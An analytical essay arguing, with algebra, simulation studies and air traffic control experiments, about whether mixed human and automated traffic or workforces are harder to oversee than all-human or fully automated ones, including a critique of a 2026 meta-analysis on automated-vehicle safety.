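# Why partially automated populations may be harder to oversee than fully automated ones

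## The claim, and what makes a mixed population hard to oversee

A field of work is partially automated when machines do some of the jobs and people do the rest. Most technologies that replace human labour go through this stage, often for decades. Driverless taxis share streets with human drivers, and AI agents answer some of a company's customers while employees answer the others. Someone, such as a traffic authority, a shift manager or an air traffic controller, has to oversee the whole system, and this may be hardest while it is partially automated.

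The automation share, p, is the fraction of participants, vehicles or tasks that are automated, from 0 (all human) to 1 (all machine). The oversight burden is the attention, skill and staff an overseer needs to notice failures, trace their cause and correct them in time. The claim is that this burden is higher at some share between 0 and 1 than at either end.

An intermediate peak means that some partly automated populations do worse than an all-human one, even though full automation would be an improvement. This is a stronger claim than that machines are better than people at a job, which would only lead us to expect a half-automated population to do better than an all-human one and worse than a fully automated one.

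An early version of this claim comes from road-safety research. In *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles*, a short white paper from the University of Michigan, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) concluded that while cars needing no human control shared the road with ordinary ones, "safety might actually worsen, at least for the conventional vehicles". This period would be long because vehicles stay in use for many years. The average American car or light truck was then 11.4 years old, and in 2002 about 13.3% of the light trucks sold 25 years earlier were still on the road. The period might never end if some people simply prefer to drive.

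Sivak and Schoettle worried about what human drivers lose while they share the road with self-driving cars. Drivers predict what another vehicle will do based on the place, the type of vehicle and even the age and sex of the person at the wheel. They also make eye contact and act on the response, which a self-driving car doesn't give. As a hint that expectations matter, Sivak and Schoettle cited their earlier finding that in several types of two-vehicle crash, collisions between two men were rarer than expected and collisions between two women more common, possibly because men predict other men better. That is thin evidence for a claim about machines, and they wrote that the effects on safety "remain to be ascertained".

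A critique from the same month, Driverless Future's *Accident rates of self-driving cars*, objected that the paper raised valid questions and then rephrased them as conclusions. It added that too much pessimism would be the worse mistake, because it could delay a technology that saves thousands of lives, whereas regulators would step in quickly if the cars turned out to be unsafe. The complaint about method is fair, because "might worsen" is hard to refute and the white paper doesn't estimate how dangerous a meeting between a person and a machine is. The argument about regulators is weaker, because it assumes they would notice trouble early, and in a mixed population they may notice it late. Changing Lanes' *The 50% Problem* has since made the claim bolder, placing the worst of the problem at automation shares between 45% and 55%.

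### Mixed populations and shared tasks

People and machines can mix in two ways. In a mixed population, some members are people acting for themselves and others are machines, as when a robotaxi and a human driver reach the same junction. Problems arise in mixed encounters, which are interactions between a person and a machine. In a shared task, a person and a machine split a single job, as when a car steers and brakes while its driver watches the road. Problems then arise mainly at the handover, when control passes from one to the other.

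The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A separate lane for automated cars removes many mixed encounters but doesn't help a driver who has two seconds to take back the wheel. If every car on a road drove itself under a driver's supervision, there would be no mixed encounters in the strict sense, but driver and machine would still share the task in every vehicle.

In real traffic, manually driven and automated vehicles interact. *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) models a road with some vehicles that people always drive and others that switch between automated and manual modes. When the automation meets conditions it can't handle, the driver must take over promptly, and the sudden change is likely to disturb the surrounding traffic.

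### What "harder to oversee" can mean

"Harder to oversee" can mean at least five things. The most obvious is that more harm occurs, such as crashes, injuries or botched orders. Behaviour can also become less predictable without anyone getting hurt. The overseer may have more work to do, or may notice errors later. And when something goes wrong, it may be harder to decide whose fault it was.

The burden on an overseer and the harm a system does can change independently. A controller may prevent any increase in accidents by working twice as hard, so the burden doubles while the harm stays the same. Harm can also rise without adding to the burden, when a system does more damage for reasons no overseer could have affected. Most studies measure harm or performance, so their results are only indirect evidence about the burden.

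*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models crash liability as a game between drivers, a car manufacturer and a lawmaker. In the model, the law splits the loss from a crash by comparing each party's care with a legal standard. The lawmaker's choice of standards changes who pays only when a human-driven car and an automated car collide. Two human drivers face the same standard, so it doesn't affect how they split the loss, and when two automated cars collide, their manufacturer pays for both. The result for two automated cars depends on the model's assumption that there is one manufacturer. With several, the firms could also dispute who should pay, though a mixed crash would still add the question of how to compare a person's lapse with a design decision.

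### The arithmetic of encounters

For harm, a little algebra shows what the claim requires. Suppose that participants meet in pairs and at random. Both are human with probability (1 − p)², both are machines with probability p², and the encounter is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). Di and colleagues use the same three shares. Write r_HH, r_HM and r_MM for the risk in a human–human, human–machine and machine–machine encounter. The average risk per encounter is then

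R(p) = (1 − p)² r_HH + 2p(1 − p) r_HM + p² r_MM.

When the first few machines arrive, they almost never meet each other, so they turn some human–human encounters into mixed ones. This raises risk only if r_HM is greater than r_HH. When the last few people leave, mixed encounters become machine–machine ones, which lowers risk only if r_HM is greater than r_MM. Risk can therefore peak at an intermediate level of automation only if mixed encounters are more dangerous than both human–human and machine–machine encounters.

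Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the location of the peak:

p* = (r_HM − r_HH) / (2r_HM − r_HH − r_MM).

If r_HH = 10 and r_MM = 2, in any unit of risk, machines among themselves are five times safer than people among themselves. The outcome then depends on r_HM.

| Automation share | r_HM = 8 | r_HM = 12 | r_HM = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 8.75 | 10.25 | 13.25 |
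| 50% | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 75% | 4.75 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak | none | about 10.3, at 17% | about 13.6, at 36% |

With r_HM at 8, mixed encounters are four times as dangerous as meetings between machines, yet every step of automation lowers the total. At 12, the total peaks only about 3% above its starting level. The transition looks alarming only when mixed encounters are twice as dangerous as human ones. Because R is quadratic, it returns to its starting value at exactly twice p*, so the population is worse off than before automation until the automated share reaches 33% when r_HM is 12, and 71% in the last case.

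Mixed encounters are always most common when machines make up half the population, but harm can peak at a different share, p*. If machines are safer among themselves than people are, p* lies below one half and approaches it only as r_HM grows very large. So a claim that the danger peaks at 50% also assumes either that machines are no safer than people or that mixed encounters are overwhelmingly bad.

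The curve of mixed encounters is also flat on top. They make up 50% of all encounters at p = 0.5, 48% at 0.4 or 0.6, and still 37.5% at 0.25. Salim Furth argues in Market Urbanism's *The 5% problem*, a reply to the Changing Lanes essay, that a share of 50% can't be a disaster if 25% is basically fine, because the same situations arise at both, only at different frequencies. Furth expects the true peak at a much lower share, because human drivers learn. His analogy is that bicycles confuse drivers most in places that have few of them. In the formula, this means that r_HM falls as p rises. Furth admits that the 5% figure is a guess, but the reasoning holds for any population in which people get better with practice.

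The formula also makes sense of Sivak and Schoettle's qualification that safety might worsen at least for conventional vehicles. A human driver's own risk per encounter is (1 − p) r_HH + p r_HM. If r_HM is 12, that risk rises steadily from 10 towards 12 as the share increases. At a share of 90%, the population's average risk has dropped to about 3.9, while each remaining human driver faces 11.8. Someone who looked only at the average would call the transition a success and miss the increased risk to people still driving.

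In the base case of the model by Di and colleagues, crashes between people and machines peak when about half the cars are automated, while total crashes keep falling as the automated share rises, as in the r_HM = 8 column. Total crashes did peak at an intermediate share when the manufacturer was made to care far more about the cost of sensors than about crash losses. The cars were then much less careful than the human drivers, and safety deteriorated until the share reached about 40%. Di and colleagues thought this case might be unrealistic, but it illustrates that r_HM depends partly on what a company chooses to spend.

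They also tried to tie the rates to data. For encounters between people, they used a study of 109 drivers over about a year, which recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, or roughly 0.008 crashes per incident (they print 0.08, apparently a slip). For mixed encounters, they used data from the robotaxi company Waymo, which had 25 collisions against 9,359 disengagements (moments when a person had to intervene in the automated driving), or 0.0027 collisions per disengagement. Taken at face value, these rates would make mixed encounters about a third as dangerous as human ones, and there would be no peak at all. But the rates aren't directly comparable, because one is per incident and the other is per disengagement. The low rate of harm in mixed encounters was also partly the result of human overseers stepping in, so it can't show that their work was light.

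### Handovers and variance

The calculation is different when people and machines share a task. Suppose a job has n consecutive steps, each assigned to a machine with probability p, independently of the others. Control changes hands between two neighbouring steps with probability 2p(1 − p), so the job has 2p(1 − p)(n − 1) handovers on average. A 20-step job averages 9.5 handovers when p is 0.5 and 3.4 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

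Unlike the risk formula, this one peaks at one half regardless of the abilities of people and machines. If every handover takes the overseer the same effort, this part of the burden must peak at an intermediate level of automation. The weak point is the assumption of random assignment, since no sensible manager would choose at random which steps of a job to give to machines.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which a person has to verify what an AI produces. When several AI steps in a row form a chain, the person checks only the output of the last one. Giving a middle step to a human breaks the chain and adds another check. A firm may therefore give a step to the AI even when a person would do it better, to avoid breaking the chain.

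Demirer and colleagues looked for such chains in a standard American database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. About 13% of the tasks counted as AI-executed, and these came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks. If AI-executed tasks were scattered independently at that share, runs in a long job would average about 1.15. Differences in how much occupations use AI explain some of the gap, but the runs were also longer than when the researchers shuffled the order of tasks within each occupation. A language model had supplied that order, but business processes whose order practitioners had written down showed the same pattern, with shorter runs. A hundred AI-executed tasks would form about 87 runs if scattered independently, but form about 69 at the observed average length, so the handover formula overstates the number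 of interruptions, though so far only moderately.

The number of checks follows a similar curve. Under random assignment, a job contains on average p + p(1 − p)(n − 1) separate machine runs, each needing one check at its end. A 20-step job therefore needs an average of 5.25 checks when half the steps are automated, but only one when all of them are. Full automation reduces the overseer's workload but delays detection, because an error in step 2 isn't checked until the end of step 20.

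Predictability has its own formula. Suppose an overseer watches some quantity, such as the gap each driver leaves to the car ahead, and can't tell which cars are automated. The variance the overseer sees is

(1 − p) σ_H² + p σ_M² + p(1 − p)(μ_H − μ_M)²,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance within each group. The last term is what mixing adds, and it vanishes at both ends. As an invented example, let people keep gaps of 1.5 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let machines keep 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance is 0.25 with people only and 0.01 with machines only, but 0.38 in an even mixture. Machines that are perfectly regular among themselves can still make the road as a whole less regular.

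Here too, the peak appears only if the squared difference between the two means exceeds the difference between the two variances. If the machines in the example kept gaps of 1.9 seconds, closer to human habits, the variance would fall steadily as machines replaced people. Designing machines to behave on average as people do is therefore one way to avoid the peak.

Labels are another, because an overseer who knows which cars are automated can judge each against its own group, and the extra term disappears. But the overseer then has to keep track of which cars belong to which group. Strybel, Vu and colleagues (2011), in *Situation Awareness, Workload, and Performance in Midterm Nextgen*, describe this problem in air traffic control, where some aircraft can receive text instructions by data link and others need a voice call. They mention an earlier experiment in which 70% of aircraft had data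 link and controllers tried to send text messages to aircraft without it.

### What air traffic controllers reported

Air traffic control is one of the few fields where researchers have measured the overseer's burden itself under different mixes. The most direct comparison is Forest and Hansman's *Experimental Analysis of the Integration of Mixed Surveillance Frequency into Oceanic ATC*. Nine trainee controllers, about three weeks from certification, each worked three short simulated scenarios. In one, every aircraft reported its position every 30 seconds and had to stay 50 nautical miles from the others. In another, every aircraft had newer equipment that reported every second, and the required separation was 20 miles. In the third, half the aircraft had the newer equipment and half did not.

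On a five-point scale of difficulty, the trainees rated the old system 2.83, the new system 2.11 and the mixture 2.83, so upgrading half the fleet didn't make the task feel easier. When they ranked the scenarios afterwards, 67% ranked the mixture hardest. Difficulty therefore peaks at the mixture in the rankings, while in the ratings it stays level and drops only when the whole fleet is upgraded. The time the trainees took to recognise conflicts didn't differ significantly. The displays labelled every aircraft by type, which suggests that labels alone don't remove the burden. All nine trainees said that if an old and a new aircraft were on course to conflict, they would rather move the new one because they trusted its position more, so operators that had paid for better equipment would get more diversions.

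This was a mixture of equipment, with human pilots in every aircraft, so it supports the claim by analogy. *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace* (Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues) describes a NASA simulation that came closer to mixing people and machines. Software kept the equipped aircraft apart by itself, and four experienced participants handled the unequipped ones by voice, along with any conflict between the two kinds. The number of unequipped aircraft rose from about 5 to about 20 during each run, while the number of equipped ones stayed near 0, 15, 30 or 45.

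If aircraft mix at random, conflicts between equipped and unequipped aircraft should grow in proportion to the number of equipped aircraft, and they roughly did. At the three higher levels, these conflicts averaged 14, 26 and 45 in the sector near Indianapolis and 14, 22 and 31 in the one near Kansas City, while conflicts among unequipped aircraft hardly changed. The participants' workload also rose, and at the higher levels they had to turn aircraft away. But the experiment added automated aircraft without reducing the number of unequipped ones, so total traffic more than doubled, and the effect of mixing can't be separated from the effect of heavier traffic. Kopardekar and colleagues concluded that mixed operation was feasible up to a limit and that strict segregation was unnecessary.

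Earlier experiments don't settle the matter, and published accounts of them conflict. Kopardekar and colleagues describe an experiment by Corker's team in which controllers' workload was highest when 80% of aircraft, the largest share, were free to choose their own course. Strybel and colleagues, citing a report by the same team from a year earlier, write that shares of 80% and 100% reduced workload. Who is responsible for the machines may matter as much as how many there are, and this may partly explain the scattered results. In the Corker experiment as NASA describes it, controllers were still responsible for aircraft whose intentions they could only guess. In a different experiment, controllers had no duty to separate the self-managing aircraft, and their workload barely changed even as the number of those aircraft in the sector rose from 8 to 28.

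Changes in the share of equipped aircraft may also burden controllers. In a simulation, Strybel and colleagues had a small group of retired controllers work traffic that was half equipped throughout, or that shifted midway from 25% to 75% equipped or the other way. The controllers' answers to questions about the state of the sector slowed by about 3 seconds on average when the share dropped from 75% to 25%, but didn't slow when it stayed at half. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but the static formulas leave out any effect of a changing share.

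### Keeping people and machines apart

All these calculations assume that people and machines meet at random. They often don't, because somebody separates them or machines cluster where they work best. If a fraction s of encounters stays within type, the share of mixed encounters drops to 2p(1 − p)(1 − s). In the example with r_HM = 20, keeping half of all encounters within type lowers the peak from 13.6 to about 10.6 and moves it from a share of 36% to 21%. With r_HM = 12, separating a third of them is enough to remove the peak.

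City-wide averages can mislead. If 10% of a city's cars are automated, and all of them are in a central district that carries a fifth of the traffic, mixed encounters make up 10% of the city's total, compared with 18% if the automated cars were spread evenly. The city as a whole therefore looks well separated. But inside the district half the cars are automated and half the encounters are mixed, so whoever oversees it faces the highest share of mixed encounters that random mixing can produce.

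Separation can also change the rates themselves. When Di and colleagues gave automated cars their own lanes in the model, the manufacturer no longer had to pay for collisions with human drivers and chose cheaper sensors. Total crashes were then higher than on shared roads until about 60% of cars were automated.

That result violates the other assumption behind the arithmetic, that r_HH, r_HM and r_MM stay fixed while p changes. Human drivers may violate it too, by taking more or less care as automated cars become common. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, gives some evidence that they don't. Drivers kept longer gaps when more trucks were automated, but only because they were more often behind a truck. Traffic is the natural place to test whether the rates stay fixed, since drivers choose their own level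 of care. Warehouses and customer-service desks are better for testing random mixing, because a manager can decide who meets whom there.

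## Simulated traffic as the share of automated cars rises

Automated cars are still a small minority on public roads, so researchers have to simulate traffic in which 30% or 70% of cars are automated. Dozens of studies now trace how near-misses change as the share rises. Their results differ on whether near-misses are more common at intermediate shares than at low ones, and much of the difference comes from how the modellers set up their simulations.

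### How a simulation counts near-misses

A typical study copies a real road into traffic software, fills it with simulated human drivers, and then replaces them in steps with automated cars. *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Motorways* (Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, 2019) did this for part of the M1 motorway in England. Road sensors supplied traffic flow and speed minute by minute. An instrumented car drove the route for 156 minutes and recorded how quickly it was closing on the vehicle ahead. The researchers tried several settings of the human driver model and adjusted the one that controls how early a driver reacts to a slower car until the simulated approaches resembled the recorded ones.

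The automated cars are "connected" (they can exchange data with each other) and follow a rule the researchers wrote. An automated car stays 0.6 seconds behind the car ahead if that car is also automated. Otherwise, it looks for another automated car up to 200 metres away in a neighbouring lane and moves in behind it if there is room. If it can't, it stays in its lane and drives more cautiously. The automated cars therefore gather into platoons, which are closely spaced lines.

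Traffic software isn't built to reproduce crashes, so these studies count traffic conflicts. A program from the US Federal Highway Administration reads every vehicle's path and projects each one forward at the vehicle's current speed. It records a conflict if the time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles would collide, is within 1.5 seconds. A car closing on another at 5 metres per second has 2 seconds left at 10 metres, which doesn't count, but 1.4 seconds at 7 metres, which does. The program also uses post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it.

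Papadoulis and colleagues point out that a 90% drop in conflicts needn't mean 90% fewer crashes. They had data only for the human drivers, so they assumed how the automated cars would behave. The automation in their model also never breaks down.

### Junctions where conflicts rise first

The best evidence for an intermediate peak comes from Virdi, Grzybowska and colleagues (2019), in *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They raised the share of automated cars in steps of 10% and counted conflicts at four kinds of junction, including priority junctions, where traffic on the minor road gives way, and diverging diamond interchanges, where the two directions of a road briefly swap sides as it crosses a motorway.

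| Junction | Change in conflicts at a 20% share | Change at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signalised intersection | +22% | −48% |
| Priority junction | −87% | −100% |
| Roundabout | −62% | −98% |
| Diverging diamond interchange | +33% | −81% |

The same cars with the same software made two kinds of junction safer and two more dangerous. At a 20% share of automated cars, the unweighted average of the four changes was a fall in conflicts of about 24%. An authority that watched only a network-wide average could see an improvement while conflicts rose by a third at one type of junction.

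The signalised intersection fits the encounter formula from the previous section. If conflicts are set at 100 with no automated cars, reach 122 at a share of 20% and drop to 52 at 90%, the formula makes mixed encounters about 1.8 times as risky as those between two human drivers, and encounters between two automated cars about a quarter as risky. Conflicts would then peak about 26% above their starting level at a share of 34%, and return to that level only at 67%. The curve is reconstructed from two published figures, but it has the shape we would expect if the claim were true.

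The formula doesn't fit the results for the diamond interchange. To match the result at 20%, mixed encounters would have to be more than twice as risky as encounters between human drivers, but to match the result at 90%, they would have to be no riskier. Furth attributed such a fall in risk as the share rose to people getting used to automated cars, but simulated drivers don't learn. More likely, cars queueing at an interchange affect each other in groups, and the formula covers only pairs.

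In *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets*, Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2020) used the same control software in a model of the Geelong Ring Road in Australia to study how the remaining human drivers fare. They counted conflicts per human-driven car, including only those in which a human driver was following another vehicle. The rate fell until the automation share reached 60%, then rose again. It was zero at 100% only because no human drivers remained.

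At a 90% share of automated cars, conflicts (near-misses) also tended to have a shorter time-to-collision than in all-human traffic. But the simulated collisions happened at smaller differences in speed, which suggests less severe crashes.

This result partly supports Sivak and Schoettle's worry about conventional vehicles, though the trouble appears late in the transition, when few human drivers remain. The evidence is also weak, because Sinha and colleagues ran each scenario with only three random seeds, and at a 90% share the rate depends on the small number of human-driven cars remaining. They suggest that human drivers can't adapt to the synchronised behaviour of automated cars, but their model represents human drivers with a standard formula, so the rise doesn't show whether real people would adapt. Leaving out conflicts in which the automated car is behind also removes half of the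 ways a mixed encounter can go wrong, or go better than one between human drivers.

Other simulations have also found that conflicts increase at low shares of automated cars. In *Autonomous Vehicles in the Traffic Ecosystem*, a review of 51 studies, Butilă, Voinea and colleagues (2026) conclude that conflicts may rise at shares below about 40% and that benefits become consistent above 75–80%. They cite only two studies for the early increase. The largest reductions in conflicts, around 90%, come from two or three simulations with coordinated platoons, while most of the other studies report reductions of 20–60% at very high shares. The review also describes a 2025 analysis of motorway merges in which automated cars brought no safety gain below a 20% share and a measurable one above it, a milder finding than a rise in conflicts at low shares.

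### A motorway where conflicts fall from the start

Papadoulis and colleagues found no peak when they simulated traffic on the M1. They modelled an hour of late-morning traffic for each weekday, with 15 runs per scenario. The table gives the range of their results across the five days, followed by two columns calculated from their counts. The last column, added for comparison, depends only on the automation share.

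| Automation share | Fall in conflicts | Conflicts left, all days | Conflicts left between two people | (1 − p)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 12–47% | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50–80% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| 75% | 82–92% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| 100% | 90–94% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

As the share of automated cars rose, conflicts between human drivers fell almost exactly as fast as encounters between them would if cars met at random. Automated cars added very few conflicts. They were involved in about 5% of conflicts when they made up 25% of cars, and in 40% when they made up 75%. Per encounter, a conflict was only about 5–7% as likely when an automated car was involved as when both drivers were human, whether or not the other vehicle was automated. With mixed encounters that safe, the number of conflicts cannot peak at an intermediate share.

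This result follows largely from the rule the researchers gave the automated cars. An automated car behind a human driver changes lanes if there is another automated car to follow, and otherwise takes extra care. At a 75% share, the platoons of automated cars were more than eight cars long and left human drivers largely isolated in their own lanes. Papadoulis and colleagues give this as one reason why automating the last quarter of cars achieved so little.

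The average trip on the simulated Monday also got slower, from 727 seconds with no automated cars to 874 seconds with only automated cars, because long platoons formed behind slow leaders. Some of the safety gain may come from slower and more uniform driving. The remaining conflicts clustered around the slip roads, where cars have to change lanes, so it makes sense that a motorway with few junctions gives a more favourable result than a signalised intersection, where cars can't control which vehicles they encounter.

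It is unclear whether automated cars help more in heavy or light traffic. In a simulation of the M1, a 25% share of automated cars helped most on Friday, the busiest day. In a different simulation, a 50% share reduced crashes more off-peak (by 48.5%) than in peak traffic (by 34.9%).

### What 49 studies show on average

The broadest attempt to combine such results is Taheri, Yang and colleagues' *Advancing safety through connected and autonomous vehicles*, a meta-analysis from March 2026. It covers 354 results from 49 studies published between 2015 and 2024. For each result, the researchers computed the safety gain as the percentage drop in conflicts compared with the same road without automated cars. They then pooled the results at each share of automated cars.

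To correct the averages, the researchers first used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many disappointing studies are missing from the literature and adds hypothetical ones in their place. They then removed a few results that had a large influence on the average and reran the analysis.

| Automation share | Gain after trim-and-fill | Gain after also removing outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
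| 20% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 60% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 70% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 80% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 39.4% |

Taken at face value, the final column shows traffic improving with each increase in the share of automated cars, starting from all-human traffic. Most of the improvement comes at high shares. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, which Taheri and colleagues extended, found a similar pattern, with gains of 4.2% at a share of 10% and 43.4% at 90%.

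However, the gains come only slightly later than they would if they grew in proportion to the share. A curve fitted to the nine final values rises roughly with the share to the power of 1.25, so doubling the share multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The values also fit the encounter formula reasonably well if mixed encounters are about 12% safer than human ones and encounters between machines about 46% safer. Under that fit, risk would not peak at an intermediate share, because mixed encounters would be slightly safer on average than human ones.

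This finding is less trustworthy if the review left out studies that found more conflicts. Its search looked for texts containing "safety improve", "safety enhance" or "safety increase", along with terms for automated vehicles, conflict measures and penetration rates. A study that reported a deterioration might not use any of these phrases. Many such studies would still mention the hope of improved safety somewhere, so the search may not have missed them all.

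The formula for the standard error is a more serious problem. The standard error measures how uncertain a result is, and the meta-analysis gives more weight to results with a smaller one. If g is the safety gain as a fraction and n the number of simulation runs, Taheri and colleagues use

SE = √( g(1 − g) / (n − 1) ).

This is the formula for a proportion, such as the share of voters who support a party, which can't be negative. If conflicts rise by 22%, as at Virdi's signalised intersection, the safety gain g is −0.22 and the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The result then has no standard error and can't be weighted. Taheri and colleagues must have left such results out, altered them or calculated their weights differently, but they don't explain which in the article.

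Leaving out junctions where conflicts rose could change the average result a great deal. With automated cars at a 20% share, conflicts fell by an average of about 24% across Virdi's four junctions. Without the two junctions where conflicts rose, the average fall would be about 75%.

The same formula distorts positive results in the other direction. Two of the results that Taheri and colleagues removed came from one study of a low-speed urban network. One showed a gain of 1.4% with a standard error of 0.027, and the other a gain of 13.1% with a standard error of 0.077. The smaller gain would get about eight times the weight of the larger one, though a later adjustment for differences between studies narrows the gap. The formula gives a small standard error to any result close to zero, and nothing about the simulations justifies the extra weight.

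The standard-error formula may also have distorted the test for missing studies, which checks whether less precise studies report larger gains. Under this formula, the standard error grows with the gain up to 50% and shrinks after that. At low shares of automated cars, most gains are well below 50%, so larger gains come with larger standard errors and the test can indicate missing studies even when there are none. At high shares, the gains fall on both sides of 50% and the effect largely cancels. Taheri and colleagues found strong signs of publication bias at shares from 10% to 60% and little at 70% to 90%, which is what the formula alone would tend to produce. Trim-and-fill may therefore have corrected for a bias that was partly an artefact of the formula.

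Removing outliers had surprisingly large effects on the average gain. At a share of 30%, dropping one motorway merge simulation that showed a gain of 88.7% cut the average from 18.5% to 8.0%. At 90%, the researchers dropped a result of 45.0%, and the average fell from 49.0% to 39.4%. Removing a below-average value normally raises an average, so most of that fall probably came from running trim-and-fill again on the reduced data. The final curve is smooth largely because of these removals. Before them, the gain dipped between shares of 40% and 50%.

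The meta-analysis also covers vehicles with levels of automation from driver assistance to full self-driving, and some of the studies are about connected cars that people still drive. A 50% share can therefore mean that half the cars drive themselves or that half the drivers receive electronic warnings.

These problems bias the averages in different directions, so the true values could be higher or lower than the published ones. The 39.4% gain at a 90% share is large enough that its sign is probably right, but the 2.8% gain at a 10% share is so small that a few omitted increases could turn it into a loss. Even a perfect average wouldn't rule out local peaks like the ones Virdi and colleagues found. Taheri and colleagues call their results indicative rather than definitive, and suggest managed lanes for the early stages.

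### How the assumed driving style decides the answer

*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Control Delay & Safety* (Arshad, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) varies only how the automated cars drive in a model of a signalised interchange in Dubai that handles more than 5,000 vehicles an hour. The cars follow one of three driving styles defined by a European research project and now included in the simulation software. A cautious car keeps 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, a normal one 0.9 seconds and an aggressive one 0.6 seconds. The styles also differ in how quickly the cars accelerate.

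| Style, at a 100% share | Conflicts | Change in conflicts | Change in average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers only | 881 | – | – |
| Cautious | 1,491 | +69.2% | +90.6% |
| Normal | 646 | −26.7% | +3.5% |
| Aggressive | 453 | −48.6% | −7.5% |

With cautious cars, full automation is much worse than no automation. Arshad and colleagues attribute this to abrupt braking and frequent stops, which raise the risk of rear-end collisions. So the benefit of full automation, a premise of the claim of an intermediate peak, also depends on driving style.

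The result also depends on how a conflict is defined. For the figures above, a human driver following another car had a conflict if the time-to-collision fell below 1.5 seconds, but an automated car had one only if it fell below 1.0, because machines react faster. When Arshad and colleagues applied 1.5 seconds to all vehicles, conflicts rose with the share of automated cars for all three driving styles, apart from a dip of 2.3% with aggressive cars at a share of 50%. The halving of conflicts in the table thus depends on the lower threshold for automated cars. A lower threshold is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much lower it should be. The problem doesn't affect every model equally. Papadoulis and colleagues used the same threshold for every vehicle and found that moving it between 1 and 3 seconds hardly changed their percentages.

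Driving rules can even make collisions peak in mixed traffic when fully automated traffic has none. Yagyu's *Behavior-rule dependence of capacity gains and hysteresis suppression* uses a very simple model of a ring road divided into cells, where each car moves a whole number of cells per time step. Human drivers leave at least one cell free as a safety margin and sometimes brake at random. Modellers often give automated cars an advantage by removing this margin, so that a car can move as far as the cell where the car ahead has just been. This caused no collisions among automated cars at any density Yagyu tested, because the car ahead always moved on in time. The rule fails when an automated car follows a person who suddenly brakes, and in one mixed run cars overlapped in 2,515 of 3,000 time steps.

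In this model, human drivers and automated cars crash constantly when they share the road, though each group is safe on its own. The danger comes entirely from mixing them, so it peaks at an intermediate share of automated cars. Yagyu treats this as an error in the model and gives every car the same margin from then on, and a real manufacturer would notice if its cars ran into human drivers. But the error would never show up in a test with only automated cars. Milder versions could go unnoticed on real roads for the same reason, if developers tune cars mainly against copies of themselves.

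With that error fixed, Yagyu compared the road's capacity under different driving rules. All-human traffic reached a maximum of about 0.33 cars per time step. Automated cars that behaved like people but never braked at random raised the maximum to 0.83 at a share of 100%. Cars that used a well-known formula with settings taken from human drivers lowered it at every share tested, to about 0.27. When Yagyu doubled how hard these cars could accelerate and brake, the maximum rose to about 0.40. These results are about capacity, but they show again that a modeller can reverse the effect of automated cars at a given share by changing how the cars drive.

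A peak in delays can also come from a model's settings. *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Ahnan and Yun, 2026) simulates a toll road in Jakarta. The average delay rose from 54 seconds to 91 at an automation share of 10%, returned to 55 at 40% and fell to 16 at 90%. Emissions peaked at 60%, at nearly twice their starting level. But the human drivers in this model keep 5 seconds behind the car ahead, which would limit a lane to about 720 cars an hour, far below what real motorways carry. The Jakarta figures therefore add little support for an early peak in delay, though the peak may be real, since Butilă and colleagues also report delays 4–18% above the all-human level at shares of roughly 10–50%.

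### How a few automated cars can calm the traffic behind them

In all of these studies, automated cars affect safety mainly through their own encounters. A small number of them can also change how people drive around each other. On a busy road, stop-and-go waves can form without an accident or a bottleneck. This happens when the line of cars is what engineers call string unstable, meaning that a slight slowdown grows as it passes back because each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead.

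Wu, Bayen and Mehta (2018), in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, calculated how many automated cars it takes to stop these waves. Suppose that each human driver multiplies a disturbance by a factor H, slightly above 1, and that an automated car multiplies it by a smaller factor A, below 1. A line of n human drivers and one automated car is stable if

A × Hⁿ ≤ 1.

If H were 1.03, for instance, 16 drivers in a row would enlarge a disturbance by about 60%, and an automated car that cut the enlarged disturbance to 62% of its size would just cancel the growth. In the full calculation, both factors depend on how fast the disturbance oscillates, and the condition has to hold at every frequency that human drivers amplify. The automated car must also never get too close to the vehicle ahead or fall too far behind.

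With typical values for human drivers, one automated car could stabilise up to 16 human-driven ones, a share of about 6%. Under some conditions, even fewer automated cars would calm traffic. The best controller the researchers found responded to how quickly the gap was changing and to how far the car's speed was from the steady speed of the traffic, but hardly at all to the size of the gap.

This is a counterexample to the claim that partial automation is the hardest stage, and it occurs at the shares where mixed encounters should begin to cause trouble. Each automated car makes the drivers behind it smoother and more predictable, including in their encounters with each other, so r_HH in the encounter formula would fall as soon as the first automated cars arrived. Smoother traffic removes many of the occasions for sudden braking, though it isn't necessarily safer.

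The benefit comes from cars designed to damp traffic waves. Wu and colleagues note that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can amplify speed changes when several cars using it follow each other. The automated cars in Yagyu's model weren't designed to damp waves either, and the tendency of jams to persist once formed barely changed until 40% of cars were automated. It fell markedly only above 60%.

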